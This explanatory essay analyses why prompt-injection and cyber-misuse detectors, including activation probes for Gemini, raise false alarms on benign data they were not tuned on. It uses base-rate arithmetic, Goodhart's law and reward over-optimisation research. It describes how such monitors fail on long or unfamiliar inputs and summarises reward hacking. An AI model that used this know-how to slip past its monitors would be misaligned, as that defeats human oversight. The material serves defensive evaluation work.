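# Why tuned detectors raise false alarms on benign data they were not tuned on

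## What is a detector's false-positive rate, and what does tuning maximise?

A detector is a rule or model that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters are detectors, as are the systems that monitor a company's computers for intruders. Developers of large language models also use detectors to screen what goes into their models, mainly for requests for help with serious crimes such as cyberattacks, and for prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page, email or document, hoping that a model reading it will obey. Some detectors are text classifiers, prompted language models or written lists of patterns to match. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that work on a larger model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text).

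All detectors raise false alarms on harmless, or benign, inputs. To reduce these, developers tune a detector by trying many versions on a fixed collection of attacks and benign examples and keeping the one with the best result. That result can be very misleading. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that reached an F1 (a summary of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) above 0.98 on held-out data, but it flagged about a third of a set of benign, security-related prompts from outside sources. Such a gap can arise because the best of many versions scores best partly by luck on the tuning collection, and because that collection may lack kinds of benign input that appear elsewhere.

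### The basic measures

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, that 100 of them are malicious, and that its detector flags 90% of the malicious inputs and 0.1% of the benign ones. A day's traffic then looks like this, in round numbers:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.15.

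So a detector that errs on one benign input in a thousand still hands its operators eleven false alarms for every real one. If the FPR is 5%, there are about 50,000 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 0.2%. Writing π for the base rate, the share of all inputs that are malicious, the general formula is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the FPR is also tiny. Raising the TPR barely helps, because it cannot exceed 100%.

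In computer security, the argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He set out to show that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, contrary to what he took to be the received view. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every trace needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same FPR and a TPR of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate half of all alarms being false. He thought this assumption was generous, because research on control rooms in power stations and mills suggested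 that most operators would have stopped trusting the device by that point.

Actual alert queues look much worse than that. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. It also cites analysts who describe "false-positive rates" approaching 99%. They presumably mean that 99% of their alerts are false, which is a precision of about 1%. A detector with an FPR of 99%, as defined above, would flag nearly everything. The two usages are easy to confuse because both are common.

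Test sets tend to hide the base-rate problem because about half of their examples are attacks. In Shire and Kim's test data, 53% are. On such a mix, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% has an F1 of about 0.95. Raising the FPR fiftyfold, to 5%, lowers the F1 only to about 0.93.

Another common summary, AUROC, is the chance that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one. It ignores where the threshold lies, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to whether to switch one on. For example, a detector that scores every attack above 99% of benign inputs but below the other 1% has an AUROC of 0.99. At any threshold that catches an attack, it also flags that 1%, which in the example above means 10,000 false alarms a day. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates separately how well a detector ranks prompts and how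 well it makes allow-or-block decisions under a limit on false positives.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that a prompt-injection detector must work at a very low FPR because there is far more benign traffic than attack traffic. They set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on their benchmark's benign data. At that setting, PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4% of attacks, while their own detector caught 65.3%.

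### An FPR belongs to a detector and a benign population together

A detector's TPR and FPR do not depend on the base rate, but they are not fixed properties of the detector. The FPR is an average over a particular set of benign inputs, so it depends on which inputs are in the set.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the detector is a language model prompted to judge whether an input is malicious. With one prompt, which cast the model as a security analyst, the detector caught 93% of indirect injections and had an FPR of 18.9% on that test's mixed benign prompts. Its FPR was 40.6% on OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions for language models, and 91.1% on the benign emails in BIPIA, a prompt-injection benchmark.

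Better detectors also have false-positive rates that vary with the type of benign data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. At one fixed threshold, the probe they selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, 1.23% of very long ones, 6.71% of benign cybersecurity questions and 11.48% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. The last two groups are hard negatives, benign examples that resemble attacks.

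If traffic is a mixture of such groups, its overall FPR is the weighted average

FPR = w₁·FPR₁ + w₂·FPR₂ + …,

where each w is a group's share of the benign inputs. With the figures just given, a service whose benign traffic is 99% short coding prompts and 1% cybersecurity questions would see an FPR of about 0.8%. A security firm where the split is half and half would see 3.7% from the same probe at the same threshold. And if nobody has measured one of the groups, or nobody knows its share, the sum can't be completed.

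It therefore matters which benign data a false-positive rate was measured on. The *tuning benign set* is the benign examples that developers use to train the detector, choose among candidates or set the threshold. *External benign data* come from a source that developers used for none of these steps. *Target traffic* is the inputs the detector will receive in use.

Sometimes a detector's FPR carries over to benign data it was not tuned on. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an email-assistant challenge whose organisers set up four defences, aiming to keep each one's FPR below 5%. They later ran the defences with unchanged settings on 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron collection. The four rates were 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7%, all below or close to that limit. Flagging an email whenever any of the defences flagged it gave a rate of 10%. When a system combines defences to decide what to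 block, the relevant FPR is that of the combination.

Small scoring conventions also affect the measured FPR. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its metrics, except where it explicitly counts refusals as flags. A model's refusal to process a harmless page may therefore not count towards its FPR, though a user of a live system might notice little difference between a refusal and a block.

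### The reward

Tuning needs a single number to maximise. In its simplest form this reward is

R = TPR − λ·FPR,

with the TPR measured on a set of known attacks and the FPR on the tuning benign set. The factor λ (lambda) is the price of false alarms: how many percentage points of recall one would give up to lower the FPR by one point.

The base rate should enter into that price. Suppose a missed attack costs c_m and a false alarm costs c_f. The expected loss per input is π·c_m·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·c_f·FPR, and dividing through by π·c_m shows that minimising the loss is the same as maximising R with

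λ = (c_f / c_m) · (1 − π) / π.

In the example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, (1 − π)/π is about 10,000, so setting λ = 1 treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms. The choice of λ also affects which detector scores higher. At λ = 1, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% has R = 0.899, while one with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 5% has R = 0.91, despite raising fifty times as many false alarms. At λ = 10, the first scores 0.89 and the second 0.46.

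Kramár and colleagues published their loss, a weighted average of error rates with weight 50 for false positives on unrelated benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They chose thresholds by minimising this loss on their validation data, which contained only unrelated benign prompts and short attacks. On those data, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the reward above with λ = 10. The weight for hard negatives therefore affects only the final test score, not the choice of threshold.

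A reward can imply a decision threshold even if nobody sets one. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a small language model closes security alerts it judges false and sends the others for review. It earns +1 for closing a false alert and 0 for sending one for review, and −1 for closing a real attack and +0.5 for sending one for review. If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review, so closing has the higher expected reward when p is below 0.4. On attack types missing from its training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning on this reward, and between 43% and 86% afterwards, across six runs. These results are consistent with the reward moving the model towards the 0.4 threshold, but they do not establish that it did, and each run had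 few effective updates.

Tuning can change nearly everything about a detector. Training adjusts a classifier's weights. Developers can also compare architectures and repeat the training from different random seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Developers can also move the threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the best validation F1, which is a different reward from R but is used in the same way. If the detector is a prompted language model, developers can reword the prompt. Four wordings in *When Benchmarks Lie* gave TPRs on indirect injections from 11% to 93%.

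Analysts also tune written rules, usually by hand. When an intrusion-detection rule fires on a harmless backup program, an analyst adds an exclusion for that program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed nine years of edits to SigmaHQ, a large public repository of such rules, and counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 withdrawals. The analysts don't write down a formula for R, but they are lowering the FPR on the benign activity they have seen.

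The detector with the highest possible R flags exactly those inputs that are more than λ times as frequent among the tuning attacks as among the tuning benign examples. A kind of benign input that is missing from the tuning benign set has a frequency of zero there, so flagging it doesn't lower R, however large λ is. Suppose the phrase "system prompt" occurs in some of the tuning attacks and in none of the benign examples. A detector that uses the phrase as a marker (a feature, pattern or rule that it relies on to flag an input) gains recall without adding false positives on the tuning set. It will then also flag an engineer's question about how to write a system prompt.

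### Goodhart's law

The general worry here is known as Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was the narrower claim that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control.

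Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms, two of which bear directly on tuned detectors.

- **Regressional**: whoever selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its measured value.
- **Extremal**: strong selection leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between measure and goal, and there the link may no longer hold.

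(Their other two variants, causal and adversarial, concern interventions that break the link and other agents who exploit it.)

For a detector, the measure is R on the tuning data and the goal is roughly R on the target traffic. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law corresponds to *selection error*, the part of the rise in FPR that comes from picking the candidate that scored best on a finite sample. *Coverage error*, the part that comes from kinds of benign input missing from the benign tuning set, loosely matches the extremal variant. A narrow benign set gives a misleading FPR even for an untuned detector. Tuning can make this worse by favouring markers that seem to cause few false alarms only because the set lacks the benign inputs that would trigger them.

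Most of the AI literature on Goodhart's law studies a different case, in which the language model is optimised and the classifier stays fixed. The classifier is a reward model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against such reward models and tracked the score from a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. The gold score rose and then fell. When they drew n answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's behaviour and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it.

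Tuning a detector reverses these roles, because the classifier changes while a set of labelled examples stays fixed. The process doesn't generate new text to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so they stay hidden until the detector receives benign inputs from another source.

The amount of data behind the measure also matters in the language-model case, but adding more helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is a limit on how far the language model may drift from its starting point. If K is not the binding limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. They liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve.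 Picking a detector by its score on a finite sample is noisy in much the same way.

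## Why does tuning make the measured rate too low?

When tuning ends, developers know their detector's FPR on the tuning benign set. Write this as F_tune. Write F_source for the FPR the detector would have on an unlimited supply of new benign inputs from the same sources, and F_target for its FPR on the target traffic. The amount by which the measured rate is too low then splits exactly into two parts:

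F_target − F_tune = (F_source − F_tune) + (F_target − F_source).

The selection error is F_source − F_tune, and the coverage error is F_target − F_source. Collecting more benign data from the same sources reduces the selection error but not the coverage error.

### Selection error

Suppose a developer chooses a single marker before looking at any benign data, and it flags none of n benign examples. If its true FPR on the sources of those examples is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n (the 3 is ln 20, rounded). The 95% upper limit on the FPR is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 300, the limit is 1%.

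The rule of three fails if the marker was chosen because it scored best in a search. Suppose a script tries 1,000 markers, each with a true FPR of 2%. Each marker has a chance of 0.98^300, or about 0.23%, of flagging none of the 300 examples, so on average two or three of the thousand will flag none. If the markers err independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one will flag none. Tuning keeps these lucky markers. A developer who applies the rule of three to one of them gets an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate.

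The usual correction spreads the 5% risk of being wrong over all k candidates. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05/k, which gives an upper limit of about (3 + ln k)/n. For a marker with no false positives, the limits are:

| Candidates tried | 300 benign examples | 3,000 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

The number of benign examples a developer needs grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of markers tried. After trying 1,000 markers, a developer needs 990 benign examples instead of 300 to bring the limit back to 1%.

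In practice candidates differ, and some really are better than others. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which the measured score is the true score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. On average, the share of a candidate's apparent advantage that is real is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

Suppose the markers' true FPRs have a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With 300 benign examples, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points to each measured FPR, so on average only about 28% of a marker's apparent advantage over the mean is real. A marker with a measured FPR of 0% therefore has a true FPR of just under 1.5% on average. With 3,000 examples, the real share rises to about 79%.

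So far the developer has fixed the list of candidates in advance. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive work, in which the experimenter sees how earlier models did on the test set before designing the next one. Most tuning is adaptive, so a correction must allow for every candidate the process could have ended with. Suppose a developer makes 20 rounds of changes and after each round chooses between two next steps, depending on whether the score improved. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible end points, so the bottom row of the table applies even though the developer tested only about 20 detectors. Real tuning seldom comes near this worst case, but it explains the advice in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. If people use the test set repeatedly and pick the model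 with the smallest test error, that error understates the true one, "sometimes substantially".

Similarity between candidates reduces the bias from tuning, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) indicates. If the thousand markers were small variations on one pattern and flagged nearly the same inputs, then usually either all of them would look perfect or none would. The chance that at least one did would be close to 0.23% instead of 90%. The corrected limit would still be valid but far too cautious.

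*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) gives some idea of how often selection does harm. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as model size. Overtuning occurs when the search moves to a setting with a better validation score but worse test performance than one it had already found. About 60% of the runs examined had no overtuning. This is reassuring about the choice of detector but less so about its reported FPR, which can be too low even when the detector is the right choice.

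### Coverage error

Suppose that a service's benign traffic is 70% ordinary chat, 20% coding and 10% discussion of security, and that its detector has an FPR of 0.1% on chat, 2% on coding and 30% on security discussion. The overall FPR is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 0.07% + 0.4% + 3% ≈ 3.5%.

Developers whose benign tuning data contains only chat will measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about one thirty-fifth of the true rate. Their data leaves out security discussion, which makes up a tenth of the benign traffic but produces 86% of the false alarms.

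With a million chat prompts, the developers would know the FPR on chat to within about 0.006 percentage points, but they would learn nothing about the FPR on the other 30% of their traffic, which is coding and security. If they are certain only of the chat figure, the overall FPR could be anywhere from 0.07% (if no benign coding or security prompts are flagged) to 30.07% (if all of them are). In general, the range of possible overall FPRs is as wide as the share of traffic that nobody has measured. A confidence interval computed from the tuning set leaves out this uncertainty because it covers only sampling error on data of the same sort.

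A benign set can easily end up narrow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) observe in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that training sets are often biased samples because some data are easier to collect than others. Public collections of chat prompts, for example, are usually easier to get than a bank's internal emails or a security team's working notes.

### How tuning makes coverage error worse

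The chat-only example did not depend on tuning, but tuning tends to select the detectors for which the missing kinds matter most. Consider two markers:

| | TPR | FPR on tuning set | FPR on external data | R on tuning set (λ = 10) | R on external data (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Marker B | 95% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.94 | −0.25 |

Both markers have the same FPR on the tuning set, so B has the higher reward there whatever the value of λ. Making false alarms more expensive therefore can't correct the choice. On the external data, A is better whenever λ is above about 1.3. (At λ = 1, B would still be better, but a service where attacks are rare would set λ far higher.)

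Choosing between A and B by coin toss would give an average external FPR of about 6%, while maximising the reward would give 12% every time. So the narrow benign set gives too low a figure for a given detector and, combined with tuning, has also led to a worse detector.

The same thing happens with longer lists of markers, and with the millions of weight settings that training searches through. A broader marker usually catches more attacks, but it also flags more of the benign inputs that share words or structure with attacks, and the reward falls only if the tuning set contains such inputs. So some gaps in a benign set matter much more than others. For a cyberattack detector, leaving out recipes is probably fairly harmless, since a marker broadened to catch more requests for malware is unlikely to start flagging them. Leaving out benign discussions of malware matters more, because the broader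 marker could flag those without lowering the reward.

### What theory adds

Much of the relevant theory comes from work on language models optimised against a reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for keeping the best of n answers, d(α − βd), dates from 2022 and uses for d the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from the best of 1,000 answers to the best of 60,000 raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They proposed the formula on the basis of data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it as far as n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, they fitted a different curve:

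gold score = d(α − β log d).

This also rises and then falls, with its peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) if the logarithm is natural.

Their reading of the two constants matches the division between selection error and coverage error fairly well. They attribute the part of the shortfall that shows up in α to regressional Goodhart, or selecting for noise. In their simple noise model, this can make the true score rise more slowly than the measured one but can't make it fall. The gold scores did eventually fall, which they think was mainly due to extremal Goodhart, with β reflecting the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. Under simplifying assumptions, they also calculate that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback would reduce the harm from β and leave the harm from noise unchanged.

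Later work has confirmed the basic pattern and answered some of the questions Gao and colleagues left open. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation persists whether developers use reinforcement learning, train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, or only select among finished answers. The survey explains that, in general, strong optimisation pushes a model into the "null space" of whatever evaluates it, meaning changes in behaviour that don't affect the evaluation. For a tuned detector, that space includes false alarms on kinds of benign input missing from the tuning set.

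Aouad and colleagues studied how true gain depends on the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, and recorded the highest true gain each could support. A curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only around half. For the smallest reward model, √log M and plain log M could not be distinguished from the data. They conclude that the amount of optimisation, measured as KL divergence, should grow only with log M.

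Over-optimisation is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, each with a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then dropped as they optimised the proxy harder. That percentage depends on which worlds and proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but their explanation is more general. They represent every possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward as a direction. If the directions of the true reward and the proxy are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, which may lower the true reward. Each further turn brings the same risk, so a drop is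 more likely when optimisation is stronger or the angle between the two directions is larger.

Detector tuning has a similar boundary, because the FPR on the tuning set can't go below zero. Until it reaches zero, removing false alarms can raise the reward, and this also lowers the FPR on the target traffic to the extent that it contains the same kinds of benign input. After that, only catching more attacks can raise the reward, and broader markers do this while raising more false alarms on kinds of benign input missing from the tuning set. A tuning FPR of exactly zero is therefore a reason for suspicion if tuning continued after reaching it.

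The severity of over-optimisation depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error assumed to be independent of G, and ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, M gradually stops being informative about G at the top, but extremely slowly. If G is bounded and ξ has a heavy tail, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible, pushing M higher eventually makes G worse. In the heavy-tailed case, they suggest selecting at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

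Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the measure is pushed up | Case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent discrepancy |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though the measure becomes uninformative | Goal and discrepancy both normal, with the goal varying more |
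| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent discrepancy |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest when the goal is low |

Selection error is relatively mild. The chance error in an FPR measured on a reasonably large sample is an average over many examples, so it is close to normally distributed and has thin tails. The selected detector's true FPR is higher than its measured FPR, but searching harder doesn't on average make the detector worse than the alternatives.

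Coverage error can be much nastier, because the discrepancy is then tied to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for the normal case shows how. If G has variance a, ξ has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps a + c positive. If the discrepancy instead varies more than the goal and is largest where the goal is lowest, a + c can be negative, in which case selecting for a higher measure lowers the goal even without heavy tails. For example, at λ = 10, the goal (the reward on external data) is 1.00 lower for marker B than for marker A, but the discrepancy is 1.15 higher, so the measure is 0.15 higher. Tuning favours broad markers, whose false alarms are the least likely to show up in the tuning set.

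These theorems describe limits as M grows without bound, but a false-positive rate can't exceed 100%, so they don't apply exactly here. They still suggest that the harm from tuning depends on how the unmeasured false alarms are spread over the candidates. Tuning does little harm if all candidates have about the same number, but a lot if a few candidates have very many and also have the highest recall.

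### Does reusing a test set matter in practice?

A serious objection to this concern is that machine-learning researchers have tuned their models against the same few public test sets for years, and later checks found little damage. On Kaggle, a competition platform, contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their position in a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, calls such findings a deep surprise and accepts that heavy reuse has not been much of a problem in practice.

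In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had by then used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest models lost the least, although they should have lost the most if repeated tuning had caused the drop, since they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. Each point of accuracy gained on the original test sets went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed.

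This is good evidence that selection error is often small, but it doesn't bear on coverage error. The final test sets in the Kaggle study came from the same distribution as the public ones, so they could not have revealed a missing kind of input. In Recht and colleagues' study, accuracy did fall, by what they say is about five years of progress on ImageNet. They attribute the fall to slightly harder images in the new sets, and could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Small differences in how people selected the images reduced accuracy more than test-set reuse had over a decade, even though the researchers were carefully trying to reproduce the same data. Moving a detector from chat prompts to workplace email changes the data much more.

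Even selection error is a bigger problem for detectors than for image classifiers. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 examples. With that many, the corrected limit for the best of 1,000 markers with no false positives is about 0.1%, compared with 3.3% for a benign set of 300. An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters for an image classifier with 75% accuracy, but for a detector that is supposed to have an FPR of 0.1%, it is ten or twenty times the target. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical results that reusing a test set does less harm when there are many classes, and a detector has only two, compared with ImageNet's thousand.

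Selection error can't account for the largest gaps unless the benign set is tiny. If a marker's true false-alarm rate on inputs from its own tuning sources were one third, its chance of flagging none of 300 benign inputs would be about 1 in 10^53. No search tries enough markers to find one that does this by chance. When a detector with almost no false alarms on several hundred benign tuning examples flags a third of an external benign set, coverage error is almost certainly the main cause.

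For tuning, the most important part of the objection is Recht and colleagues' finding that the image classifiers kept the same order on new images. Markers A and B show that detectors may not keep theirs when the data change. If they always did, developers could trust their choice of detector and would only need to correct its reported FPR. The new images were slightly harder versions of the old ones, which is a milder test than adding a kind of input on which the candidate detectors differ by a factor of 24.

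### A three-point test

Three measurements are enough to separate the two causes. Developers measure the finished detector's FPR at one fixed threshold on the tuning benign set, on a fresh sample from the same sources, and on benign data from an external source. An invented example:

| Benign data | Flagged | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | 0 of 300 | 0% | Not valid after a search |
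| Fresh sample, same sources | 60 of 3,000 | 2.0% | 1.5–2.6% |
| External source | 240 of 2,000 | 12.0% | 10.6–13.5% |

The rise from 0% to 2% is selection error, and the rise from 2% to 12% is coverage error, so a bigger sample from the old sources could remove at most two of the twelve percentage points. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson, which Recht and colleagues also use and which remain valid for very small proportions. With no false positives, the one-sided version gives the rule of three.

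Recht and colleagues divide a drop in accuracy in the same way, into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a remainder due to chance in the new sample. They had no fresh sample known to come from the original distribution, so they couldn't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for any single model and had to infer the answer from the pattern across many models. Detector developers can avoid this by splitting their benign data at random before tuning starts and setting one part aside. Collecting the fresh sample later is riskier because sources change, and Recht and colleagues found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce a distribution even with the original instructions. Developers also have to remove near-copies of tuning examples from the fresh sample, or it will partly repeat the tuning set and the selection error will look too small. If they adjust the detector after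 seeing the result and test it again on the same sample, that sample has become part of the tuning set.

The external figure warrants more caution than the other two. It is exact only for the source it came from, and another source could easily give 1% or 40%. It measures the coverage error for the target traffic only to the extent that the external data resemble that traffic, so reporting several external sources separately is more informative than reporting one.

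Testing an early version of the detector as well shows how much of the coverage error is due to tuning. If the early version already flagged 12% of the external data, the fault was there from the start and the narrow benign set hid it. If the external FPR rose from 1% to 12% during tuning while the FPR on fresh data from the old sources stayed at about 2%, tuning raised the reward by making the detector flag benign inputs that the tuning set didn't contain.

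## What happened when detectors were searched for automatically?

Kramár and colleagues tuned many probes for Gemini on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Nearly all the probes had a low false positive rate on short benign prompts. On long ones, the rates ranged from 0% to 82%.

### Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

When Gemini 2.5 Flash processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe takes these lists from one middle layer, scores each token, and combines the token scores into a single score for the prompt. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model judge the prompt.

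The benign data differed at each stage:

| Stage | What it decides | Benign data |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The probe's weights | Short prompts, including traffic from one Google service; short and multi-turn hard negatives about security |
| Validation | The random seed and the threshold | 8,283 short non-coding prompts, including traffic from a second service |
| Test | Nothing, in principle | 33,132 short coding prompts; hard negatives; 812 very long coding prompts |

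Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding whole public code repositories before or after coding requests from the short test set. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They deliberately used different data for validation and testing so that no threshold would be fitted to the test distribution. They left long prompts out of training because of the cost, which was 22 times higher when they included them.

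The loss is the weighted average described earlier. False positives on ordinary prompts weigh most in it because attacks are very rare, and false positives on hard negatives weigh least because Kramár and colleagues thought it acceptable to flag one occasionally. With thresholds set on the validation data, the probes gave these results:

| Probe | How it combines token scores | FPR, short coding prompts | FPR, long coding prompts | Long attacks missed |
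|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, attention-trained | Sum of maxima, in use only | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, default number of heads | Sum of maxima | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
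| Rolling means (the selected probe) | Maximum of averages over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve | Maxima and minima, with learned weights | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% |

The 20-head MultiMax probe flags 667 of 812 harmless requests on long prompts. Its false positive rate on short prompts is 1.12%, close to the linear probe's 1.05%, so a developer who looked only at short prompts would see little wrong with it.

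### Why taking a maximum fails on long prompts

MultiMax has several heads. Each head scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds these scores together. One harmful sentence can therefore raise the score of a prompt of any length, which is why Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for long contexts.

Benign text also gets more chances to score high, however. Suppose that one token in a million of ordinary code scores high enough to push a prompt over the threshold, and that tokens err independently. The chance that a benign prompt of n tokens passes the threshold is then

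1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n,

which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The probe and the threshold are the same in both cases.

Errors on real tokens are correlated because an odd passage tends to produce several high scores together. This reduces the effective number of chances for a false alarm, but that number still grows with length. If token scores follow a bell curve, the typical maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so going from 1,000 tokens to 900,000 raises it by about 1.5 standard deviations. A threshold chosen on short prompts doesn't account for this rise. The arithmetic doesn't by itself explain why 20 heads did so much worse than the default number.

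Averaging has the opposite fault, which is that it misses attacks in long prompts. A harmful request of 50 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code contributes one part in 18,000 to a plain average. The linear probe had a low FPR on long prompts only because it flagged almost nothing that long, and it missed 99% of the attacks. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed 88% because the harmful tokens were diluted. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it flagged no long benign prompts, although they introduce MultiMax partly as a remedy for attention probes that flag too many long prompts.

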